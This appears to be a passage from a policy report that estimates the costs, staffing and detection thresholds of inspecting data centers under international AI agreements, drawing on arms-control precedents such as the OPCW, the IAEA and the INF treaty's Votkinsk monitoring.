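The computing time may cost more than the concealment team. If the operator sets aside 20 racks for the 17 days from the start of the team's preparation to the end of the visit, it gives up about 590,000 accelerator-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $1.2 million, nearly five times the $250,000 budget suggested earlier for the team. Using a single rack for the first exercise would reduce this to about $60,000 and could still test the log and the meters.

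A permanent inspectorate would need far more people. Suppose it visited 1,000 data centers twice a year, sending eight inspectors for five days each time, including travel. If each inspector spent 200 days a year on visits, the inspectorate would need 400 inspectors. The OPCW has about 100, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

Pay is likely to be a problem. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 400 inspectors would cost $52 million a year at $130,000 each, or $200 million at $500,000 each. Governments could afford the higher figure, which is less than a tenth of the price of the accelerators at the imaginary site. They could also save money by hiring technicians to count racks and check seals, and using the more expensive specialists only for questions about workload.

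An AI inspection agency may find it harder to keep inspectors than to pay them. The OPCW limits staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives experienced people away. They also expect AI inspection rules to need continual revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. With a similar limit, the agency would lose experienced inspectors while constantly retraining the rest.

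Inspectors who live at a site avoid the delay before access but cost much more. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Doing the same at each of the 100 largest data centers would require 3,000 inspectors.

In 2023, Baker estimated the direct costs of inspecting AI chips, calling the approximations extremely rough. If the world had 2.5 billion relevant chips, and a serious violation required 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. Interruptions to data centers would cost about 0.006 percent of gross world product, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections.

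The estimate depends heavily on the size of the violation. If 1,000 chips were enough to matter, inspectors would have to examine about 5.8 million a year. But Baker's allowance for disruption is generous, because it assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, examining one chip in each of the 138 racks in the exercise would take up about 330,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.05 percent of the site's annual capacity. By comparison, checking the inventory of a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, and the plant usually shuts down during the check.

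### How small a violation must inspectors catch?

These costs rise quickly if inspectors must rule out every conceivable way to cheat. Panda and McKeon argue that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. They accept that governments cannot ignore worst cases when a technology could have grave consequences, but warn of the harm in acting on uncertainty about a rival. They note that the IAEA aims for timely detection of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, so it does not have to account for every gram.

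If inspectors in the exercise planned for a single false rack instead of 20, they would have to open 950 racks instead of 138. The three pairs of inspectors would need almost 53 hours, and the host would have to expose nearly every rack. A first exercise should therefore plan for 20 false racks. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, which supports starting modestly.

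The argument is less persuasive for an agreement with a very low training limit. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, even one hidden rack could eventually exceed the limit. The treaty's supporters chose a low limit because they believe that one forbidden model could be catastrophic. A mock inspection can show what enforcing that limit would require, but governments must decide whether the danger justifies it.

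In practice, politics may influence that decision more than danger does. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged only 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. The highest scores went to treaties such as START I, in which two rivals had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The team chose how to weight the scores, counting the number of procedures and the depth of access most, so small differences mean little.

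Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely on reports and triggered checks, because deep access to AI systems would be harder to implement and justify. The organizers of a mock inspection could test that lighter approach first. Before the first run, they would write down the smallest violation they want inspectors to catch. In later runs, they would plant smaller violations until the inspectors start to miss them.
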